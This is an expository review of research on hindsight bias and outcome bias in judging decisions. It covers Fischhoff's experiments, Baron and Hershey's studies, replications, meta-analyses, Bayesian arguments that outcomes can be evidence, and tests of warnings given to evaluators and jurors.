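# Reducing Hindsight Bias and Outcome Bias in Judgments of Decisions: Warnings, Alternative Outcomes, Accountability and Outcome-Blind Review

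## Hindsight bias and outcome bias: what they are and how large they are

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even though the decision maker had the same information whatever the result. Psychologists have run experiments on hindsight bias since the 1970s and on outcome bias since the 1980s, mostly using short written cases about wars, patients and gambles. Both biases can affect any judgment made after the fact, including those in malpractice suits, accident investigations and reviews of AI systems that did damage. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from simple warnings to hiding the result from the reviewer, but a remedy for one bias may not help with the other.

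In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe a physician who misses a tumor on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. The patient sues. Another physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumor is obvious, testifies that the defendant should have seen it.

That testimony can be wrong in two ways. The witness may show hindsight bias, an error about probability, by overestimating the chance that anyone could have spotted the tumor at the time. Or the witness may estimate that chance correctly but show outcome bias, an error about quality, by thinking the defendant did worse work because the patient fell ill. Each bias can occur without the other. Someone who looks up the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago and feels they knew it all along shows hindsight bias without judging a decision. Someone who watches a friend lose a bet on a fair roulette wheel knows the exact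 odds but may still think the bet was stupid because it lost. Outside the laboratory the two often occur together, because people who took a risk look negligent when the resulting accident seems probable in retrospect. Nobes et al. (2023) trace most of the effect of outcomes on blame to that perceived negligence.

In both biases, the mistake is applying new knowledge to a past moment when nobody had it, as Roese and Vohs put it. Learning from experience is different. A physician who now has the later X-ray should use it to treat the patient.

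### How to measure them

Both measures compare groups of people who read the same case file and differ only in what they learn about the ending.

The *hindsight shift* for outcome O is the mean probability that people assign to O when they have learned that it happened, minus the mean probability assigned by a separate group who have not learned the outcome.

The *outcome effect* is the mean rating of a decision among people who learned that it had a good result, minus the mean rating among people who learned that it had a bad one.

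Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer installs an update on a company's server without waiting for the nightly backup. Three groups of 40 evaluators read the same two-page file about the decision, but two of the groups also learn the outcome. The group that reads only the file puts the chance of data loss at 15% and rates the decision 6.0 out of 10. These foresight judgments are the baseline. The group that learns the data was lost puts the chance at 35% and rates the decision 4.0. The group that learns the update went smoothly rates it 6.5. The hindsight shift for data loss is 35 − 15 = 20 percentage points. The outcome effect is 6.5 − 4.0 = 2.5 rating points. Most of this effect comes from the failure, which lowers ratings by 2.0 points from the baseline, while the success raises them by 0.5.

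To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. The result is the effect size d. A d of about 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation here were 2.5 points, the outcome effect would be d = 1.0.

An outcome effect is a measured difference in judgments. It is a bias only when the outcome gives no information about what the decision maker knew or did, and in real cases the outcome sometimes does give such information.

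### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first direct test of the hindsight shift with students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports six versions of the experiment. Each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, followed by four possible outcomes. The event was one of the following: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, or one of two psychotherapy cases. One group was not told which outcome had occurred. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of those groups got a false report. All the students then assigned each outcome a probability, with the four adding up to 100%.

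These are the means for the Gurkha war, from English-speaking students in groups of 20:

| Outcome | Students who learned nothing | Students who learned of this outcome | Hindsight shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

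Reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons (four outcomes in each of six versions). The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8, and occurred whether the report was true or false. A report roughly doubled an outcome's odds, with a larger proportional increase for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

The students also rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. One statement was that the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. In a Hebrew-language version, students rated it 5.78 if they had heard of a British victory, 4.11 if they had heard of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 if they had heard no outcome. Knowing the outcome therefore changes which facts look important, and this matters a good deal to anyone reviewing an incident from its records.

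Giving an outcome a higher probability after the fact is not necessarily an error, as Fischhoff concedes, because a result is evidence. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare suited them better than the passage suggested. Two further experiments answer most of this objection. In one, 80 new students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome above the uninformed baseline in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 points that appeared without any such instruction. In the other, 94 students guessed what other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome gave it higher figures in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points. Legitimate learning cannot explain these results, because both experiments asked what someone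 who didn't know the outcome would have said.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

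Attempts to repeat the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a mean effect of d = 0.60. One failure is by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, who preregistered their study (fixed its plan in advance). They found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight among 431 Brazilians, and a small effect, d = 0.12, when they pooled all the comparisons. The other, by Pinto in 2024, has the same extension to depressive symptoms and nearly identical wording, so it may well rest on the same data. These mixed results don't overturn the finding, which *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, traces through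 a wide variety of laboratory and real-world settings, but they do suggest that the size of the shift in Fischhoff's original groups is a poor guide to what other people will show with other materials.

### From probabilities to verdicts

Fischhoff measured judgments of probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked whether the outcome also changes how people judge the decision when the probabilities are fixed. They recognized that evaluators can have a good reason to consider outcomes. If the decision maker knew things the evaluator doesn't, a bad outcome is some evidence that those things counted against the decision. So they gave evaluators all the information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and added only the outcome, which nobody could have used when the decision was made.

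In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). One case concerned a man of 55 whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

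Across seven such pairs, the students rated the successes 0.70 points higher on average. The gap also appeared when the patient made the choice (0.48 points), so the students were not simply crediting physicians with private knowledge. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had not let the outcome affect their ratings, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

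A later experiment in the same paper used gambles for money, because a sceptic could object that medical cases never feel as complete as the experimenters claim. In one example, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel settling the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 40 students rated gambles that paid off 9.91 points higher than identical gambles that failed. They also rated people who declined a gamble 5.03 points lower if it would have paid off. A roulette wheel involves no hidden information, so this is a very clean demonstration of outcome bias.

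Baron and Hershey suggest two possible reasons why people judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know the odds. One is that judging by results is a useful rule of thumb, which people also apply in cases where it doesn't help. The other is that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision, so that the 8% risk carries more weight after a patient dies in surgery. Their data only partly support the second explanation. In one experiment, the expected change in the weight of arguments appeared for surgery that physicians chose, but not for surgery that patients chose or for decisions about testing.

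*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online, compared with twenty students in the original study. It kept the bypass case and the rating scale, but each participant saw only one version. When the physician decided, the mean rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). When the patient decided, the means were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These are large effects. If the ratings followed a bell curve, d = 1.10 would mean that a randomly chosen evaluator who heard of a success rated the physician above a randomly chosen evaluator who heard of a failure about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

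The replication by Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The four groups averaged between 4.13 and 4.49. Only 44 people answered on the "no" side, whereas seven of the eight students did in 1988. Those 44 still showed an outcome effect (d = 0.64, with a wide 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08), which is consistent with people falling short of their own standard. Most of the others seem to have thought that the outcome should count, though they answered after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it. Still, a remedy that assumes evaluators want to disregard the outcome but find it hard may not suit most of these participants.

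Neither study included a group that learned no outcome. The experiments therefore show that ratings are higher after a success than after a failure, but not whether success raises them or failure lowers them.

### Why seeing both versions shrinks the effect

In 1988 each student rated both versions of a case. This is a within-participants design. The replication was between participants: separate people rated the success and the failure. For the same physician and the same operation the gap was 0.90 points in 1988 and 1.36 in 2023, and for the patient's decision it was 0.25 and 0.86. (The effect sizes that the replication reports for the 1988 study are harder to compare, because they come from paired ratings.)

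Memory explains at least part of this. Baron and Hershey had placed the matching cases far apart in the list, but many students said that they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it whatever the outcome. The two ratings were identical in 46.4% of the pairs. People who see both versions can also notice that only the outcome differs, and those who think outcomes shouldn't matter can then easily give both the same rating. An evaluator who sees a single case has no earlier rating to match. If the decision failed, knowing that affects how the evaluator reads the whole file, and there is no successful version to compare it with.

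The comparison is not controlled, because the replication also used different participants, ran online instead of on paper, and kept only one of the fifteen scenarios, perhaps an unusually strong one. A between-participants design also does not always produce the larger effect, since Aiyer and colleagues note that some other judgment biases have been larger within participants. But real reviewers almost always see one case with one ending, so the between-participants figure is more relevant to them.

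### A finding that did not hold up

A well-known result in outcome research can also no longer be relied on. Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported in 2010 that observers judged the same behavior as less ethical when chance led to a bad outcome, especially when they could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), a team that included Bazerman, repeated one of the five studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the 2010 paper's claims. He did so on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers state who handled the data in papers they wrote with Gino. He also reports there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had access to the raw files.

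Because one of its studies failed to replicate, nobody should cite the 2010 paper as support for outcome bias in ethics, though that failure doesn't prove that outcomes have no effect on moral judgments. The evidence on decision quality doesn't depend on the paper, which dealt with ratings of how ethical an act was rather than how well someone decided.

### Pooled estimates

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have estimated the size of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an overall correlation of r = .17, which they call small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of as few as 0% of people and at most 7–27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome people hear about. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight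 Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42).

These two figures are closer than they sound, because r = .17 converts to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. Descriptions of the effect differ more than the estimates do. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), for example, cites the 2004 estimate as evidence that the effect is large. Again assuming bell curves, d = 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, a person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a person who doesn't. The right figure for reviews of decisions may be somewhat lower, because both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac-style quiz questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Comparing 0.39 with the 1.10 from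 the bypass case doesn't show that outcome bias is nearly three times as strong, because 0.39 is an average over hundreds of effects and 1.10 comes from a single vivid story.

The 2004 analysis also found that experiments that tried to increase hindsight bias got larger effects than experiments that left it alone, but those that tried to reduce it did not get smaller ones. It is less clear what this implies about any particular remedy, because the analysis compared different studies with different materials and put every attempt at reduction into one category, where several ineffective methods could mask one that works. Wu and colleagues found a method that helped. Their evaluators knew whether a blurred photograph contained a person, and had to estimate how many uninformed viewers had thought it did. Showing the evaluators where those viewers had looked reduced the bias. Remedies for hindsight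 bias therefore seem to have no good record as a class, and each needs its own evidence.

### Where hindsight bias comes from

Roese and Vohs group the causes of hindsight bias in a way that helps explain why the remedies differ so much. Some of the bias comes from memory. When people learn a result, they connect it with what they already know, and whatever agrees with it becomes easier to recall. In a 1999 experiment by Carli that they describe, participants read a story about a romantic encounter, which for some of them ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. The obvious countermeasure is to record a judgment before the result is known, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.

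In sense-making, a more elaborate process, people look for a causal story that leads to the result, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. Even a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. People may also think an outcome was easy to predict because it is easy to understand afterward. Asking evaluators to explain how things could have gone differently is meant to supply competing stories.

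The third source is motivation. People like to see the world as orderly and predictable, and they want to avoid blame. If motivation were the main cause, making evaluators answer for their judgments might give them a stronger motive to be accurate. The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the cause is mainly cognitive. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham took an asymmetry in their pooled data as a sign of this, and Fischhoff's students still showed the shift even though they had nothing at stake in a war of 1814. If the cause is mainly cognitive, trying harder should not by itself improve evaluators' judgments much.

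## When a bad outcome is real evidence of a bad decision

Careless decisions end badly more often than careful ones, so a bad outcome is often evidence of a bad decision. Most remedies for hindsight and outcome bias try to weaken the outcome's influence on the evaluator, and outcome-blind review removes it by hiding the outcome. Outcome-blind review therefore often discards useful evidence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of an organization's decisions are careless, and that careless decisions end badly 10% of the time and careful ones 5%. Out of 1,000 decisions, 200 are careless, of which 20 end badly, and 800 are careful, of which 40 end badly. Of the 60 decisions that end badly, 20 are careless, so a reviewer who knows only that a decision ended badly should raise the probability that it was careless from 20% to 33%.

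Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

odds of carelessness after the outcome = odds before × (chance of a bad outcome if careless ÷ chance of a bad outcome if careful)

The odds before are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio (the fraction in brackets) is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so the odds after are 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

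This is a modest update. Two thirds of the bad outcomes still follow careful decisions, so a reviewer who took every bad outcome as proof of carelessness would usually be wrong. A good outcome is even weaker evidence. Of the 940 decisions that end well, 180 (19%) are careless, barely below the 20% among all decisions.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that an outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the evaluator. They criticized research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that if carelessness causes accidents, an accident proves carelessness. That objection works against someone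 who goes straight from a bad outcome to a verdict, but not against someone who raises the probability of a bad decision from 20% to 33%. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias, which seems right.

### What the record leaves open

The figure of 33% applies to a reviewer who knows nothing about the decision except how it ended. Someone who has read the record starts from a different probability, and that limits how much the outcome can add. With the likelihood ratio still at 2, the updates look like this:

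| Probability of carelessness, from the record alone | After a bad outcome | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose an engineer installed an update without waiting for the nightly backup, and a careful engineer would at least have tested the previous night's copy first. If the reviewer can tell from the log whether the engineer ran that test, the later loss of data adds no evidence about it. But if the log is missing, the engineer knows whether they ran the test and the reviewer doesn't, so the loss is evidence that they skipped it.

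*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) breaks this inference into two steps. An accident is evidence that the risk was high, and a high risk is evidence that the decision maker knew it was high. The second step works only if the decision maker was in a position to know about the risk. The inference is useful only if the decision maker now cannot or will not reveal everything they knew, since otherwise the reviewer could look at that information directly.

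Courts disagree about how to handle such clues. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. A majority of the appeals court held that the fact that he was unarmed was irrelevant, because the jury must not have more information than the officer had. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters seem to have the better argument about relevance, because witnesses disputed the officer's account of a "quick movement" and the record was incomplete on that point. If clear video had shown the movement, the fact that the driver was unarmed would have been much less useful as evidence. Legal scholars are still divided, and *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*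 (Pelled, 2023) describes one side as fearing distortion by hindsight bias and the other as trusting fact-finders to update properly.

The type of outcome also matters, because it changes the likelihood ratio. Wittlin compares a patient who has a heart attack after surgery with one who has a sponge left in the abdomen. Heart attacks follow good and bad surgical work at fairly similar rates, but careful teams almost never leave a sponge behind. If careless teams left one behind 100 times as often as careful teams, finding a sponge would raise the probability that the team was careless from 20% to 96%. The legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows juries to find negligence from such accidents without proof of a specific mistake. The size of a loss can also be evidence of wrongdoing. A 2% loss on a supposedly safe investment is weak evidence against the adviser,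 but a 99% loss may point to fraud.

Reviewers can also count an outcome twice. If an organization reviews only decisions that ended badly, the 33% share of careless decisions among its cases already reflects the bad outcomes. A reviewer who starts from 33% and updates again because the decision ended badly will arrive at 50%. Wittlin makes a related point about negligence suits. Every plaintiff alleges an injury, so the injury doesn't distinguish one suit from another, but it helps explain why negligence is more common among lawsuits than among actions in general.

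Even a complete record may not be enough if the reviewer can't tell what it implies. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, imagines someone who has all the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write down one step of the analysis. One version of that step puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 0.999 and the other at 0.001. Learning that an exposed person got the cancer is a good reason to favor the first version, even though it adds nothing to what was in the data. The zeros in the table therefore hold only if the reviewer has the whole record and can read it correctly, which is a demanding condition in a technical case.

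### Three questions for a reviewer

Reviewers may have to judge whether a decision was sound given what was known at the time, how likely the harm was, or what someone should now repair or compensate. They need to use the outcome differently for each question.

To judge whether a decision was sound, a reviewer must establish what the decision maker knew and then decide whether the choice was acceptable given that knowledge. The outcome can help with the first step, as in the case of the missing log, but not with the second. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether he wins or loses, the result cannot show whether a prudent person would take that risk. Similarly, one patient's survival cannot show whether a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and works 25% of the time is a better choice than one that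 costs $50,000 and works 15% of the time.

The outcome is direct evidence of how likely harm was, unless the reviewer already knows the odds. Suppose 80% of the company's updates carry a 1% risk of data loss, 20% carry a 10% risk, and nobody can tell the two types apart in advance. Before the installation, the chance of loss is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. After a loss, the probability that this update was the riskier type rises from 20% to 71%, and the estimated risk of installing it on a similar server rises to 7.4%. The company should use the new figure for its next installation of the update, but it shouldn't judge the engineer by it, because the engineer had no way to know which type this was.

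Repair and compensation depend entirely on the outcome. The company can't restore its data without knowing which files it lost, and a court can't award damages without knowing the injury. Negligence law separates the injury from the decision by requiring a plaintiff to prove both an injury and a breach of duty. It is less clear how much punishment should depend on the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, partly because worse consequences are a clue to negligence when nobody can establish what the person knew, and partly because a simple rule may set a clearer precedent.

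An evaluator who is asked only "How bad was this?" may reasonably answer any of these questions. Baron and Hershey raise this problem about a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, in which people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was greater. Those people may have been thinking about punishment rather than how well the driver had decided. Something similar may explain why most participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues said the outcome should count, although their instructions concerned the decision itself.

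### Learning from an outcome and misremembering

The company that raises its estimate from 2.8% to 7.4% has learned something, but it would be wrong to conclude that the risk had looked like 7.4% all along. Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to show when an outcome is informative. Drawing a red card is informative about a deck of unknown composition, but not about an ordinary deck from which someone draws at random and replaces each card.

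Sanchirico considers it plainly irrational to use the outcome when estimating what one would have thought without it. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure exactly what they thought should raise their estimate of their earlier confidence when the event happens. A commenter objected that the earlier probability is fixed. That is true, but people can be unsure what it was, and the outcome can then be a clue.

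The size of the justified shift depends on how uncertain people are about their earlier estimate. Suppose a forecaster can't remember whether she gave an event a 30% or a 50% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. Her best guess of her earlier estimate is 40%. Suppose also that she is well calibrated, so that events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If the event happens, the probability that she had said 50% rises to 62.5%, and her best guess rises to 42.5%. In general, when an event happens, the justified shift equals the variance of the possible earlier estimates divided by their mean, here 0.01 ÷ 0.40 = 0.025. If she wrote the forecast down, the variance is zero, so no shift is justified.

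The same reasoning makes it harder to interpret Fischhoff's experiment in which participants estimated what other students had answered. Someone who is unsure how others would read the passage can treat the outcome as a clue to their answers. With four outcomes sharing 100%, the average estimate is 25%, so a shift of 8.7 points would be justified only if the possible answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points and the other students were well calibrated about an obscure war. Those assumptions seem generous, but some of the shift could still be legitimate.

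### How to tell an update from a bias

Hedden concludes that hindsight shifts are often perfectly rational, so hiding outcomes or asking people to consider the opposite may make their judgments worse. He allows that people may shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that researchers have often recognized the principles behind Hedden's argument and used them in their explanations. He also argues that ample evidence of both biases remains. They disagree largely about how well particular experiments rule out a rational update.

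Baron and Hershey tested whether the outcome still changed ratings when evaluators knew everything the decision maker knew. Sanchirico objects that students reading the medical cases might still have imagined that the physician knew more about the particular patient. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to prevent this by telling 29 students that the physician had no further relevant information and that nobody could discover any. They also told the students that someone else always carried out the procedure, so a death could not reflect the physician's skill as a surgeon. The analysis of decision quality included only students who agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, and these students still rated decisions with good outcomes 2.90 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30.

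That effect is hard to justify as a reasonable inference from the outcome, but it is small. For the heart operation, the gap was 4.2 points in an earlier experiment without these extra instructions and 3.0 points with them. For the liver operation, it was 5.7 points without them and 2.3 with them. Some of the earlier gap may have come from reasonable guesses about what the physician knew. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and made up of different students. Another check is to show each evaluator both outcomes side by side.

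Where information gaps are unavoidable, researchers can instead calculate how much the evaluator's estimate should have changed. Sanchirico proposes an experiment with two urns, one containing 75 red balls and 25 black, the other the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, privately shows one group a ball from it, and puts the ball back. A second group must estimate the chance that this ball was red, which is 50% at the start. If the experimenter then draws a red ball from the same urn in front of everyone, the correct answer rises to 62.5%, because the urn is now probably the mostly red one. An answer of 80% would show a bias, while 50% would mean that the evaluator had ignored useful evidence.

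Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, applied such a benchmark to judgments of whether auditors had been negligent. They compared people's reactions to bad outcomes with those implied by Bayes' rule, given their prior beliefs. With the invented figures above, someone who moved from 20% to 50% would have overreacted by 17 points, and someone who moved only to 25% would have underreacted by 8. They found that people overreacted when the calculated probability of negligence was relatively low and underreacted when it was relatively high, a pattern they call reverse outcome bias.

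A smaller outcome effect is therefore not always an improvement. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, found that remedies from earlier research reduced outcome bias when negligence was improbable but worsened the underreaction when it was probable. Their own remedy reduced both errors, but only if evaluators received it early in the judgment process.

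## Warning evaluators and telling them to ignore the outcome

The easiest remedy is to warn evaluators about the bias and ask them to ignore the outcome. An organization can do this in a few minutes by adding a sentence to a review form or to the prompt of a language-model judge. With human evaluators, such warnings have mostly failed to reduce hindsight bias, though there is some evidence that they can reduce outcome bias.

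### What a warning asks people to do

In the invented example of the engineer who installed an update without waiting for the backup, people who read only the file rated the decision 6.0, and people who also learned of the data loss rated it 4.0. To follow a warning, an evaluator who knows about the loss must notice that knowing about the loss has lowered her rating, estimate by how much, and add that amount back. If her rating is 4.0, adding half a point brings it to 4.5, while adding three points brings it to 7.0, which is more lenient than the rating from people who never heard of the loss.

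The influence is hard to notice. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, argues that people fit a new answer into what they already know so quickly that they don't experience a change of mind. In one of his experiments, people judged whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. Those who weren't shown the answer gave the correct one, Chinese, an average probability of 13%. Those who were shown it, and had to respond as if they hadn't been, gave it 32%. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, compares the effect to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when people learn that it is one.

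The outcome may also affect judgments through feelings. Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, proposed that jurors feel bad when they hear about a loss and treat that feeling as information about how much the auditor is to blame. A juror who checked whether the outcome had influenced her might then notice only a sense that the auditor had done poor work.

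Even evaluators who suspect an influence can't easily tell how large it is, because it varies from case to case. In Fischhoff's third experiment, the average probabilities given to correct answers roughly followed a straight line:

probability from people who saw the answer = 0.24 + 0.74 × probability from people who didn't

An answer that uninformed people gave a 10% chance would get about 31% from informed people, a shift of 21 points. At 50% the shift would be 11 points, and at 90% less than one. A rule such as "take off ten points" would therefore correct too little for surprising results and too much for expected ones. An evaluator could use the equation to estimate the uninformed judgment from an informed one, but only if someone had already fitted it to that kind of case. Fitting it requires a group of uninformed evaluators, whose judgments could be used instead of the corrected ones.

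Evaluators also respond differently to a warning, so the average rating can be right while every individual rating is wrong. If half the evaluators ignore the warning and stay at 4.0, and the other half add four points, the group averages 6.0. This matches the foresight rating, but each evaluator is two points too harsh or too lenient.

A warning also depends on evaluators accepting it. Most participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues said that the outcome should count, so they would have seen no reason to correct for it.

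### Warnings against hindsight bias

Fischhoff's third experiment tested both a warning and an appeal for more effort. He gave 109 people 27 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers and the correct one circled. He asked them what probabilities they would have assigned to the answers if the correct one had not been circled. One group got only this instruction. Another group also read that their answers were extremely important and that they should pay as much attention as they could.

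A third group read a thorough warning that described the bias and its direction, gave an example with numbers, and explained that people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong one. It also advised participants to look for reasons in favor of the wrong answer and not to overcorrect. The uninformed baseline came from 68 people in the previous experiment.

| Group | Mean probability given to the correct answer | Points above the baseline |
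| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not see the answer | 52.6% | – |
| Saw the answer | 62.2% | 9.6 |
| Saw the answer, urged to work hard | 61.8% | 9.2 |
| Saw the answer, warned about the bias | 63.1% | 10.5 |

The warned group did slightly worse than the group that got no warning, so these results are no evidence that the warning helped. However, the groups were not strictly random because participants chose their own sessions, and with fewer than 40 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

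Later attempts did no better. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite two studies from 1978 in which alerting people to the bias made no difference, and one from 1988 in which rewarding them for unbiased answers didn't help either. Giving people more than a single page of advice may not help. Pohl and Hell (1996), in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, found that the bias survived a full explanation and repeated tests.

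Explanations can undo some other false beliefs. Fischhoff describes a 1975 experiment in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people invented scores for how well they could tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. People still believed the scores after the experimenters admitted inventing them. A longer debriefing, which discussed why such impressions persist and how to weaken them, largely removed the belief. Fischhoff's warning also explained the cause of the bias and suggested a method, but it failed, possibly because people can discard an invented score altogether, while someone reviewing the engineer's decision must still believe that the data was lost.

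### Instructions to jurors

Kamin and Rachlinski tested a warning in a more realistic setting, a simulated trial. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to a roughly 30-minute tape about a city that could pay a bridge operator through the winter to prevent floods. In the foresight version, the students heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. In the two hindsight versions, the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. The students heard a trial and decided whether the city was liable.

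All the students had to apply the same rule. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the precaution was necessary if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This rule applies the Hand formula, a legal test that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm multiplied by its probability.

One version of the trial added a warning. Before the testimony, the judge asked the students to consider how the events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The defense attorney also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood.

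| Version | Students who found the precaution necessary |
| --- | --- |
| Foresight | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Hindsight | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Hindsight with the judge's warning | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

In both trials, with and without the added warning, the judge told the students to ignore the outcome and assess the probability from the information available when the city made its decision. The 34-point gap between foresight and hindsight appeared despite that instruction, and the added warning reduced it by less than two points. However, the groups were very small, so a rough 95% interval for the warning's effect on the share of students who held the city liable runs from a 29-point fall to a 25-point rise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the warning works, but a large benefit is still possible.

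Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have missed the warning or not acted on it. The students did not have to write down an alternative outcome, unlike participants in the experiments where such methods worked. Another possible reason is that some students chose a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match it, in which case advice on how to estimate the probability would have come too late to change their verdicts. Their estimates are consistent with this. Those who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, and those who cleared it put the chance at 6.5%. The corresponding figures in foresight were similar, at 15.9% and 7.0%.

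Other results for jurors are mixed. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) cites Smith and Greene's 2005 test of jury instructions as evidence that hindsight bias is hard to remove. *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, describes a more encouraging 2022 study by Conklin. People warned before seeing the evidence gave significantly lower estimates of the chance that the behavior in question would lead to injury than people who reviewed the same cases without the warning.

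Timing may explain this, because Kamin and Rachlinski's students had already heard about the flood when the judge first warned them. Fischhoff mentions a similar pattern in Zillmann and Cantor's study of retaliation. Mitigating evidence made people retaliate less if they heard it before the provocation, but had little effect afterward.

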